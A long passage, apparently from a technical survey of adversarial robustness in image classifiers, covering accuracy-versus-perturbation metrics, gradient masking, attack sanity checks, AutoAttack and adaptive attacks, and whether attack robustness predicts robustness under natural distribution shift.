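In practice, people estimate the area with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. For model A, the four pieces have areas of 77, 40, 22 and 4, which add up to 143. Dividing by the width of 8 gives a mean accuracy of 17.9%. For B, the pieces are 82, 77, 136 and 216, and the mean is 63.9%. Averaging the five accuracies in the table would give higher figures, 35.2% and 69.2%, because it gives too much weight to the closely spaced small sizes.

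The area also equals the average of r over the test images, with any r larger than ε₁ counted as ε₁. Model A's images are on average 1.43/255 from the nearest error that the attack found. For model B the average is 5.11/255, with the 46% of images that it still classifies correctly at 8/255 counted as if they failed at that size.

Changing the upper end of the range changes the scores a great deal, and can change which model wins.

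| Range (of 255) | Mean accuracy, A | Mean accuracy, B | R, A | R, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.0% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0 to 1 | 77.0% | 82.0% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0 to 2 | 58.5% | 79.5% | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 0 to 4 | 34.8% | 73.8% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 0 to 8 | 17.9% | 63.9% | 0.19 | 0.76 |

A has the higher mean accuracy on any range that ends below about 0.67/255, twice the size at which the curves cross. B has the higher R on every range, because dividing by clean accuracy removes the advantage A gets from its higher clean accuracy. Both scores are valid, but mean accuracy measures how often the network is right, while R measures how much of its clean accuracy it keeps under attack.

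A useless network can get a high R. For example, a network that labels every image "frog" is right on 10% of a balanced CIFAR-10 test set at every ε, so its R is a perfect 1. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that the score is also misleading when comparing tasks with different numbers of classes, because their chance levels differ. It is safest to report clean accuracy and the ε range with any area.

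A coarse grid of perturbation sizes also overstates the mean accuracy of a network whose accuracy collapses at small perturbation sizes. Testing only at 0 and 8/255 would have raised A's mean accuracy under the trapezoid rule from 17.9% to 47%, because the straight line between those two points passes far above A's real curve. B's mean accuracy would have risen only from 63.9% to 65%.

Kunhardt and colleagues trained three kinds of network 20 times each on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, using matched starting weights, and attacked them with FGSM at nine sizes from 0 to 0.3. Their smallest size above zero was 0.0125, or about 3.2/255, and a strong attack of that size may already remove most of a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy. Some of their CIFAR-10 accuracy curves also rose back towards chance at large sizes. They concluded that CIFAR-10 networks are less robust than MNIST networks. The coarse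 grid and the rebound would both have raised the CIFAR-10 scores, so neither can explain that result, though FGSM may have missed more errors on MNIST.

### Published sweeps

Mądry and colleagues varied the perturbation size ε in PGD attacks on their adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. At every ε up to the size used in training (0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10), accuracy was at least as high as at the training size. Between 0 and 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network lost an average of 5.2 percentage points of accuracy for each 1/255 increase in ε.

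Under the strongest attack tested, the MNIST network's accuracy fell only 9.5 points as the perturbation size rose from 0 to 0.3, the size used in training, but it dropped sharply soon after that. A sweep that stopped at 0.3 would have missed this drop. For an adversarially trained network, it makes sense to continue to about twice the training perturbation size if the true labels still hold there.

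*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy under FGSM at ten evenly spaced perturbation sizes, from 0 to twice the ε used in training. The training ε was 0.01 for an MNIST variant, 0.005 for CIFAR-100 and 2/255 for miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. The method is for continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the weights for each task, and training uses bounds on how far small changes to an image can move the outputs. An earlier hypernetwork method without this robust training lost accuracy steeply on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, even at small perturbation sizes.

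They also ran PGD at ten evenly spaced iteration counts from 0 to 200. Both methods lost accuracy within the first 10 to 25 steps and then held steady, which is reasonable evidence that 200 steps were enough for their version of PGD. But the second count was about 22, so the plot can't show whether the fall took two steps or twenty. Testing counts of 1, 2, 5 and 10 would have shown this with very little extra computation.

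Another of their experiments shows why every accuracy should be reported with its ε. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset, their network scored 64.33% on clean images, 52.36% under FGSM at ε = 4/255, and 52.83% under 100-step PGD at ε = 2/255. The slightly lower accuracy under FGSM doesn't show that it is the stronger attack, because its ε was twice as large. The PGD step size was 4/255, twice the allowed change, so each signed step pushed pixel values to the edge of the allowed range.

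Another published sweep is harder to use because it gives only the lowest and highest accuracy for each attack. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained networks on four smaller datasets and tested them with ε from 0.001 to 0.5. These are the results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 92.44%.

| Perturbation | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
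|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 40.32% | 51.15% |
| FGSM | 23.02% | 48.22% |
| PGD | 23.20% | 49.39% |

The noise results cast doubt on the whole table. If ε is on the 0–1 scale, the smallest noise is about a quarter of the gap between adjacent pixel values in an image file and should leave accuracy close to 92%. The best accuracy under noise was 51%, so something else, perhaps a difference in preprocessing, probably lowered accuracy by around 40 points before any attack. PGD with an ε of 0.5 could also turn every image grey and limit accuracy to 10%, but the lowest figure is 23.20%.

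DenseNet, another of the networks, has noise and FGSM results that are identical to two decimal places on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Two different perturbations would hardly ever produce such matching results. John and Behmanush's conclusion that robustness varies with the dataset and the network is plausible, but we can't tell from these numbers which of the three networks is most robust.

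### Typical levels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench ranks networks at a single ε, so each entry is one point on that network's accuracy curve. Its CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 has 99 entries, the newest from 2024. The table orders them by the lowest accuracy measured under AutoAttack or any other attack.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
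| Standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 50th of 99 | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| 1st | 93.68% | 73.71% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, a standard network classifies none of the test images correctly, a typical entry in the ranking classifies somewhat over half correctly, and the best entries classify nearly three quarters correctly. An unfamiliar defence that scores far above this range is either a large advance or was tested with a weak attack.

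Even AutoAttack figures can be too high. The network in second place would rank first on its AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. In a few cases, researchers can also prove a lower bound on accuracy. One small network has been proved to classify at least 32.24% of the test images correctly at 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its worst-case accuracy must therefore lie within that 0.4-point range, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

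The ranking omits some strong results. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, both higher than the first-placed network. Much of the gain came from training on computer-generated images. With only the original CIFAR-10 training set, a smaller version of their network scored 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under 40-step PGD. When generated images made up 90% of the training mix, it scored 94.40% and 73.77%. So a network can be robust without the loss of clean accuracy seen between models A and B, at least on this dataset.

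Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, one standard network's accuracy fell from 95.25% on clean images to 4.49% at ε = 0.25 and 0.0% at ε = 0.5. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 90.83% to 82.48% and 70.90% at the same two values. The top ℓ2 entry that Croce and colleagues list has 84.97% accuracy at ε = 0.5.

For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a smaller ℓ∞ perturbation size, 4/255, at which standard networks also score about zero. The top-ranked network in mid-2024 had 59.56% accuracy under attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) links the strong ImageNet results of that period to larger networks and the CIFAR-10 records to as many as 50 million additional training images. The ImageNet figure isn't directly comparable with the 73.71% on CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet attack uses half the ε but can push an image towards a hundred times as many classes.

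## Checking that the attack has not failed

Every accuracy under attack, including those in the RobustBench ranking, is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed errors. A high accuracy curve can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak. Croce and Hein found an extreme case in a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Its accuracy under Auto-PGD was 89.48% when the attack maximized the cross-entropy and 0.49% when it maximized a different loss.

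Such failures usually come from gradient masking, in which the network's gradients don't lead an attack to adversarial perturbations that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the design of a defence. Masking can also arise unintentionally during training.

### How gradients become useless

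Very large logits can saturate the cross-entropy loss, so that its gradient vanishes. Multiplying a network's logits of 10, 7 and 4 for three classes by 100 doesn't change which class it picks, but the second class's probability becomes e⁻³⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found that almost every gradient entry was zero in the CIFAR-10 network that had kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

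Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero. Its developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing predictions but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. This technique, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation, cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding made the network less robust.

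Randomness causes a different problem, because a gradient computed for one random draw may not help on the next. One ImageNet defence randomly resized each image and padded it to 331 by 331 pixels, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its developers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered attacking many more combinations computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of combinations at each step and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an ε of 0.031. Another defence, which randomly switches off units in the network, had been tested by its developers with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical instability reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same ε.

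Gradients can also vanish or explode when they pass through a very long computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean each image before classifying it, and its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of the cleaning step, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

The last cause is curvature close to the image. Let t be the change to one pixel value, in units of ε, and suppose the loss changes by

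$$L(t)=t^3-0.1t$$

At t = 0 the slope is −0.1, so FGSM lowers the pixel value by the full ε and the loss falls by 0.9, whereas raising the value by ε would have increased the loss by 0.9. PGD with small steps, started from the unmodified image, stops near t = −0.18 and raises the loss by only 0.012. It reaches the true maximum from the 41% of random starts that lie above t = 0.18.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports this kind of sharp curvature around images in networks trained on one-step attacks, including the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on ImageNet. One-step attacks on such networks produce perturbations that don't fool them.

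### The checks in order

Some attacks are in principle strictly stronger than others, so they should succeed at least as often. Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. recommend similar checks based on this ordering. It makes sense to start with the check that needs the least compute.

1. Compare PGD with FGSM at every perturbation size. PGD should do at least as much damage. If FGSM does clearly more, PGD is probably stuck or contains a bug. Plot the loss at each step for a few images, and try a smaller step size if it doesn't mostly rise.
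2. Remove the limit on ε. An ε of 1 on the 0–1 scale lets PGD turn any image into any other, so accuracy has to fall to zero if PGD has enough steps to cross that range. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty.
3. Add steps and restarts, and vary the step size. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack hasn't converged and the latest figure is still too high.
4. Try random noise. Take about a hundred images and draw 100,000 or more random perturbations within ε for each. If noise fools the network on an image where PGD failed, PGD needs improving, and gradient masking is a likely reason.
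5. Attack without the network's own gradients. Transfer perturbations from a similar network, ideally the same one without its defence, and run an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Both have less information than PGD and should fool the network less often. If either does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking.

Comparisons should cover individual images as well as average accuracy, because two attacks can leave the same accuracy while fooling the network on different images. The images on which only the weaker attack fools the network are the best place to look for a fault in the stronger one.

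Thermometer encoding failed the fifth check in its developers' own results. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the model lowered it only to 80%.

Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. If a network misclassifies one in a billion random perturbations of an image, testing a million of them has only a 0.1% chance of finding an error, but a good gradient attack might find one quickly. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically.

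*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) provides a simple sweep for trying out the first three checks, using attacks on a small MNIST network with no defence.

| ε | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.63% | 97.67% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 98.63% | 97.58% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

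They write that PGD did more damage at most sizes, but in their figures it did more at every size above zero. At ε = 0.02 the difference is only nine images in 10,000, or 0.09 percentage points, while changing only PGD's random start at ε = 0.15 changed accuracy by up to 0.18 percentage points. A near tie at a small size is not a concern, because the loss is often close to linear over such a short distance, and one step is then almost as effective as twenty.

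The results therefore pass the first check, and the near-zero accuracy at 0.30 is an encouraging sign for the second. It is less clear that they pass the third, because twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 0.20, while a random start at ε = 0.30 can leave it 0.60 from the edge it needs to reach. If we ignore clipping, only a third of starting values are close enough. This hardly matters at 0.30, where accuracy is already 0.41%. At 0.15, however, some values would have to move 0.30, so a longer run might push accuracy below 32.47%.

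### Networks trained to defeat one attack

FGSM can fail badly on a network trained on FGSM images. Kurakin and colleagues found one form of this failure on ImageNet and named it label leaking. The table shows accuracies for Inception v3 networks trained on one-step attacks.

| Trained on | Attacked with | Clean | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
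| One step towards the least likely class | The same attack | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | Many steps towards the least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

In the first row, the "attack" raises accuracy by up to 12 points. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's use of the true label, which the network learns to infer from the simple, predictable change FGSM makes to the image. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. They also found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 in Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. For most values of ε, the attack caused far more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leak.

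In their experiments, the effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took many steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes that leaving out the true label removes the effect. It reports higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones even when the attack had no access to true labels. It attributes this to the training itself, after which a step along the gradient's signs can lower the loss, as in the one-pixel example above.

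Whichever explanation is right, hiding the label doesn't make a one-step test reliable. The network in the second row shows no leaking and seems to have lost only about four points at 8/255. But when an attack took many steps towards the same kind of target, a network trained in the same way fell to 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of a standard model.

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) describes how training can go wrong in this way. The aim is a low loss everywhere within ε of each image, but training on FGSM images lowers the loss only at the point FGSM picks. A network can therefore satisfy the training objective with

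$$L(\theta,x_{\mathrm{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)$$

In other words, the network learns to make FGSM choose harmless perturbations, while harmful ones remain nearby.

The change can be abrupt. *Fast is better than free* (2020) uses the term catastrophic overfitting for a sudden drop to 0% in accuracy under PGD on the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows this in a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the training data, accuracy under FGSM jumped and accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed. A separate test set reveals ordinary overfitting, because the network does well on its training images and poorly on new ones. Here FGSM accuracy rose on the test images too, so only a stronger attack could reveal the problem. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network shows the same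 pattern.

Adding a random start before each FGSM step can delay the collapse but does not always prevent it. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), a network trained this way lost all its accuracy under 10-step PGD after about 70 passes through the training data. According to *Fast is better than free*, the causes include starting from the unmodified image and using too large a step. The paper proposes measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images during training and stopping when it drops, which takes little computation.

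One-step training can work. With the learnable starting point named in the 2021 paper's title, it reached 52.81% test accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 53.33% for PGD training, and took about a third of the training time. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) adds penalties to one-step training and reports that the resulting networks pass the comparisons with FGSM and with black-box attacks.

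Training on PGD images can go wrong in the same way if the PGD is weak. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) trained two MNIST networks against unusually large perturbations, ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, starting both from the weights of a network trained at 0.3. Against the PGD used in training, which took steps of 0.05, the first network had about 89% accuracy at ε = 0.4 and the second about 80% at ε = 0.5.

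The second figure is impossible as a true worst case. Uniform grey images limit accuracy at ε = 0.5 to the share of the most common digit, about 11% of the test set. Yet both networks passed a list of twelve checks based on the recommendations of Carlini and colleagues:

- PGD did more damage than FGSM, accuracy fell steadily as ε grew, and unbounded PGD brought it to zero.
- Ten restarts, 2,000 steps and targeted attacks changed little.
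- A hundred million random perturbations per image, a gradient-free attack and transferred perturbations were all ineffective.

Shaeiri and colleagues exposed the failure by using smaller steps. With 1,000 steps of 0.01, accuracy at ε = 0.5 fell from 80% to 30%. Using the gradient itself instead of its signs lowered it to between 14% and 20%. This is still above the limit of about 11%, so PGD missed errors that an attacker could have found by submitting a plain grey square. The network trained at ε = 0.4 remained robust to both stronger attacks.

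The 2,000-step check had missed the problem because it kept the original step size, so doubling the iteration count is not enough on its own. The theoretical limit at 0.5 was a better warning than any of the twelve checks. Shaeiri and colleagues compare the failure to FGSM training, because the network had overfitted to the weak PGD attack it trained on. When they retrained at 0.5 against 200 steps of 0.005, the new network's accuracy under that attack was only about 30%, which better reflects how hard the task is.

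### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

These checks take judgement, and people can easily stop tuning an attack once it gives a result they like. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to remove most of the tuning, so the user sets only the number of steps.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and carries over a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. It checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size wasn't halved at that checkpoint. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. This lets the attack explore the allowed region with large steps before searching around the best point with smaller ones.

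To deal with saturated losses, Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The DLR loss is the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with the sign reversed. For logits of 10, 7 and 4 with the first class correct, the DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so scaling up a network's outputs doesn't make the gradients of this loss vanish.

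AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

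Results for four CIFAR-10 networks at an ε of about 8/255 show why one attack isn't enough. P, Q and R stand for three defences that failed.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| P | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
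| Q | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| R | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The first row shows no apparent sign of a failed attack. The three gradient attacks agree to within half a point, and Square Attack, which uses less information, does less damage. On R, Square Attack does more damage than any gradient attack, which is the warning sign in the fifth check, and FAB doesn't fool the network on any additional images. Someone who ran only the cross-entropy attack would rank P far above Mądry and colleagues' network, although P has no robustness at this size.

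Across the 49 non-random networks, the targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. It never left accuracy more than 12 points higher than the strongest attack did, while the cross-entropy attack left it as much as 89 points higher. On the nine MNIST networks, however, Square Attack was usually the strongest, and it always lowered accuracy below the published figure.

AutoAttack is usually adequate for a standard or adversarially trained network that computes its outputs deterministically and has usable gradients throughout. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. Comparing the results of its four attacks is useful even for ordinary networks, because a large gap between them may indicate gradient masking that a stronger attack could get around. Attacks adapted to particular networks have lowered a few of the AutoAttack accuracy estimates in the RobustBench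 ranking by several points.

The standard version isn't suitable for a network with random components. FAB stops very close to the boundary between classes, so a small random variation can undo its perturbation. For such networks, Croce and Hein dropped FAB, averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step and modified Square Attack to evaluate each change by its average effect. In all nine of their tests on randomised defences, accuracy was 5.9 to 37.7 points below the published value.

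### Adapting the attack to the model

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works. The designer first attacks the whole system, including any cleaning or rejection step, to find which part stops the gradient from helping. The designer then works around that part, for example with an approximate gradient, an average over random draws or a different loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a randomised defence with its randomness fixed. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't the cause, and the attack probably has a fault. They also recommend trying any new attack on a defence already known to be broken, because it is easy to write an attack that never works.

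Hummel and colleagues' study includes a test that isn't adaptive. They rounded their PGD images at ε = 0.15 to 16 grey levels before classifying them, which raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%, but PGD had computed those images for the network without rounding. They rightly present the result only as an illustration, because an attacker who knew about the rounding could apply it when computing predictions and ignore it when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used this method to get past a similar rounding defence on ImageNet.

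"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) made the case for adaptive attacks. It examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks adapted to those seven broke six completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that the defences' developers had set for attackers. One of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and the new attacks didn't lower its reported accuracy.

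Testing tools have improved since then, so a badly chosen step size or a saturated loss is now less likely to go unnoticed. AutoAttack is now routine even in papers on other subjects. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, runs it on 1,024 validation images and cites AutoAttack's fixed settings and varied attacks as protection against common mistakes.

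An evaluation that includes AutoAttack can still be faulty. The developers of a defence called Sabre tested it with five attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) then broke it by fixing one line of code. In a reply included in the paper, Sabre's developers say they took "adaptive" to mean choosing the most suitable existing attack for each image, and left attacks designed specifically against Sabre to future work. They also say gradient-free attacks and random noise fell outside their threat model, the set of attackers they meant to resist. That misses the purpose of those tests, which is to check whether the gradient attacks are working.

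One case can't show how common such mistakes still are, and few researchers check. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

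## Does accuracy under attack predict accuracy under natural shift?

An attack that passes these checks gives a fair estimate of a network's accuracy under small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Researchers have disagreed about whether this estimate also predicts accuracy on images from new places, cameras and drawing styles.

Networks often rely on superficial patterns, such as fine textures that happen to go with a class in the training images. An attacker can exploit those patterns, and a change of scene can remove them, so a network that resists attacks might also hold up better under natural shift. The theorem of Yi and colleagues is a formal version of this idea for nearby shifts.

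In 2019, critics accepted the shared cause but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that natural images contain many superficial patterns, and that small perturbations test a network's reliance on only some of them. They cited networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only the finest detail in each picture, which looks plain grey to people. They also noted that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine patterns but more sensitive to coarse ones. In their view, robustness to small ℓp perturbations has little to do with robustness in the real world. The researchers they were answering largely agreed that such perturbations are a tiny part of what a network should withstand, but their own aim had been to show that networks use patterns people can't perceive.

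That exchange did not settle how strong the link is in practice. Measuring it requires many models, many test sets and a way to account for some models being better classifiers overall.

### Why clean accuracy has to be taken out

A classifier that is more accurate on clean images tends to be more accurate on almost any other set of images. If larger networks score higher both under attack and in fog, the two accuracies will rise together across models even if resisting attacks doesn't improve accuracy in fog. Clean accuracy is then a confounder, because it drives both.

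Allowing for clean accuracy can greatly reduce the correlation. Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on video frames and accuracy after colour changes such as brightening. Taori and colleagues allowed for clean accuracy and found correlations between roughly 0.1 and 0.5. They also used more carefully cleaned videos, so clean accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

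They proposed two measures to separate robustness from accuracy. Effective robustness, ρ, is a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is clean accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted images, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model whose clean accuracy is x. The researchers found β by converting every accuracy x to its logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), and fitting a straight line to the standard models. On this scale, an increase from 90% to 95% is almost twice as large as one from 50% to 60%.

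Relative robustness, τ, compares a model f′ that has had some intervention, such as adversarial training, with the same model f without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 75% on shifted ones, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but they would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14.

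Calculating ρ requires a baseline, so suppose standard models with 80% clean accuracy usually reach 68% on the shifted images, and those with 90% reach 81%. The first model's ρ is then 75 − 68, or +7 points, and the second's is 76 − 81, or −5 points. Now suppose someone made the first model by applying an intervention to the second. Its τ is 75 − 76, or −1 point. A useful intervention needs both a positive ρ and a positive τ. This one raised effective robustness but made the model less accurate on the shifted images, so the original is the better choice for classifying them.

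Some studies divide shifted accuracy by clean accuracy instead, which doesn't fully remove the confounder. With the baseline above, a standard model with 80% clean accuracy keeps 85% of it under shift, and one with 90% keeps 90%. The more accurate model gets the better score, although both have a ρ of zero.

### 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with some intervention meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. The conditions included PGD attacks, computed corruptions and seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, and two tests from each of two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. For each collection, one test used a single "anchor" frame from each clip. The other also used up to 20 similar frames nearby and counted an error if the model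 got any of them wrong.

Among standard models, clean accuracy explained nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% of it on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames, and 83% on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames.

The researchers then compared the remaining models' effective robustness under PGD with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05, close to zero. When they used average accuracy on corruptions instead of PGD, it was 0.24. An appendix gives correlations for all seven natural shifts, and its ImageNetV2 values differ by 0.01 from these two.

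| Natural shift | Correlation with PGD, average of four attacks | Correlation with corruptions, average |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.70 | 0.52 |

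Accuracy under PGD predicted robustness well only in the last two rows. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models that resisted attacks better than expected were no more accurate than expected on the shifted photographs, and if anything slightly less accurate.

A different perturbation size wouldn't have made accuracy under attack a good predictor. Taken separately, the four attacks had correlations between −0.05 and 0.01 with ImageNetV2, and between −0.23 and −0.01 with ObjectNet. The largest ℓ∞ size was only 2/255, but a standard model has little accuracy left to lose at larger sizes.

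Individual models show how the two kinds of robustness come apart. The accuracies under attack are averages over the four PGD attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ρ on ImageNetV2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76% | 21% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, trained with Gaussian noise | 73% | 44% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, a fast form of adversarial training | 60% | 57% | −0.03 |
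| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76% | 31% | 2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on a billion Instagram images | 85% | 24% | 1.54 |

Adversarial training nearly tripled ResNet-50's accuracy under attack but left its ImageNetV2 accuracy almost exactly on the baseline. The Instagram model did better than the baseline on ImageNetV2 but was hardly more accurate under attack than the standard ResNet-50. Training with Gaussian noise doubled accuracy under attack, as the work of Ford and colleagues would suggest, but it too did little to improve accuracy on ImageNetV2.

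The ImageNetV2 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Clean accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy so well that it leaves almost no variation for accuracy under attack to explain. Most models lie within 2 points of the baseline, while sampling error on 10,000 images is about 1 point either way. This noise pulls any correlation towards zero. ObjectNet is a better test because models vary more around its baseline, and there the correlation was negative.

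Because ImageNet-A was filtered using ResNet-50, models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%) on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate baselines for this dataset below and above ResNet-50's accuracy before calculating ρ.

Training on larger datasets was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness (ρ) of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. In *Deep Learning*, a talk that covers this study, Carlini suggests making a network more robust by training on more data and by training on the distribution shift you care about, listing the second suggestion three times.

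### Where adversarially trained models did better

Despite the high correlations for nearby video frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s classified fewer clips correctly, on average, than an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because consecutive frames look almost the same to a person, and this shift is the natural one most like a small perturbation. But for the ResNet-50 versions, the average τ was −8.5 points on the first collection and −0.7 on the second, because the accuracy lost through adversarial training outweighed the gain in robustness.

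One model, EfficientNet-L2, had both high accuracy and high effective robustness. It was trained with the NoisyStudent method on 300 million extra images. Its clean accuracy of 88.32% was the highest of all the models listed, and its ρ was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

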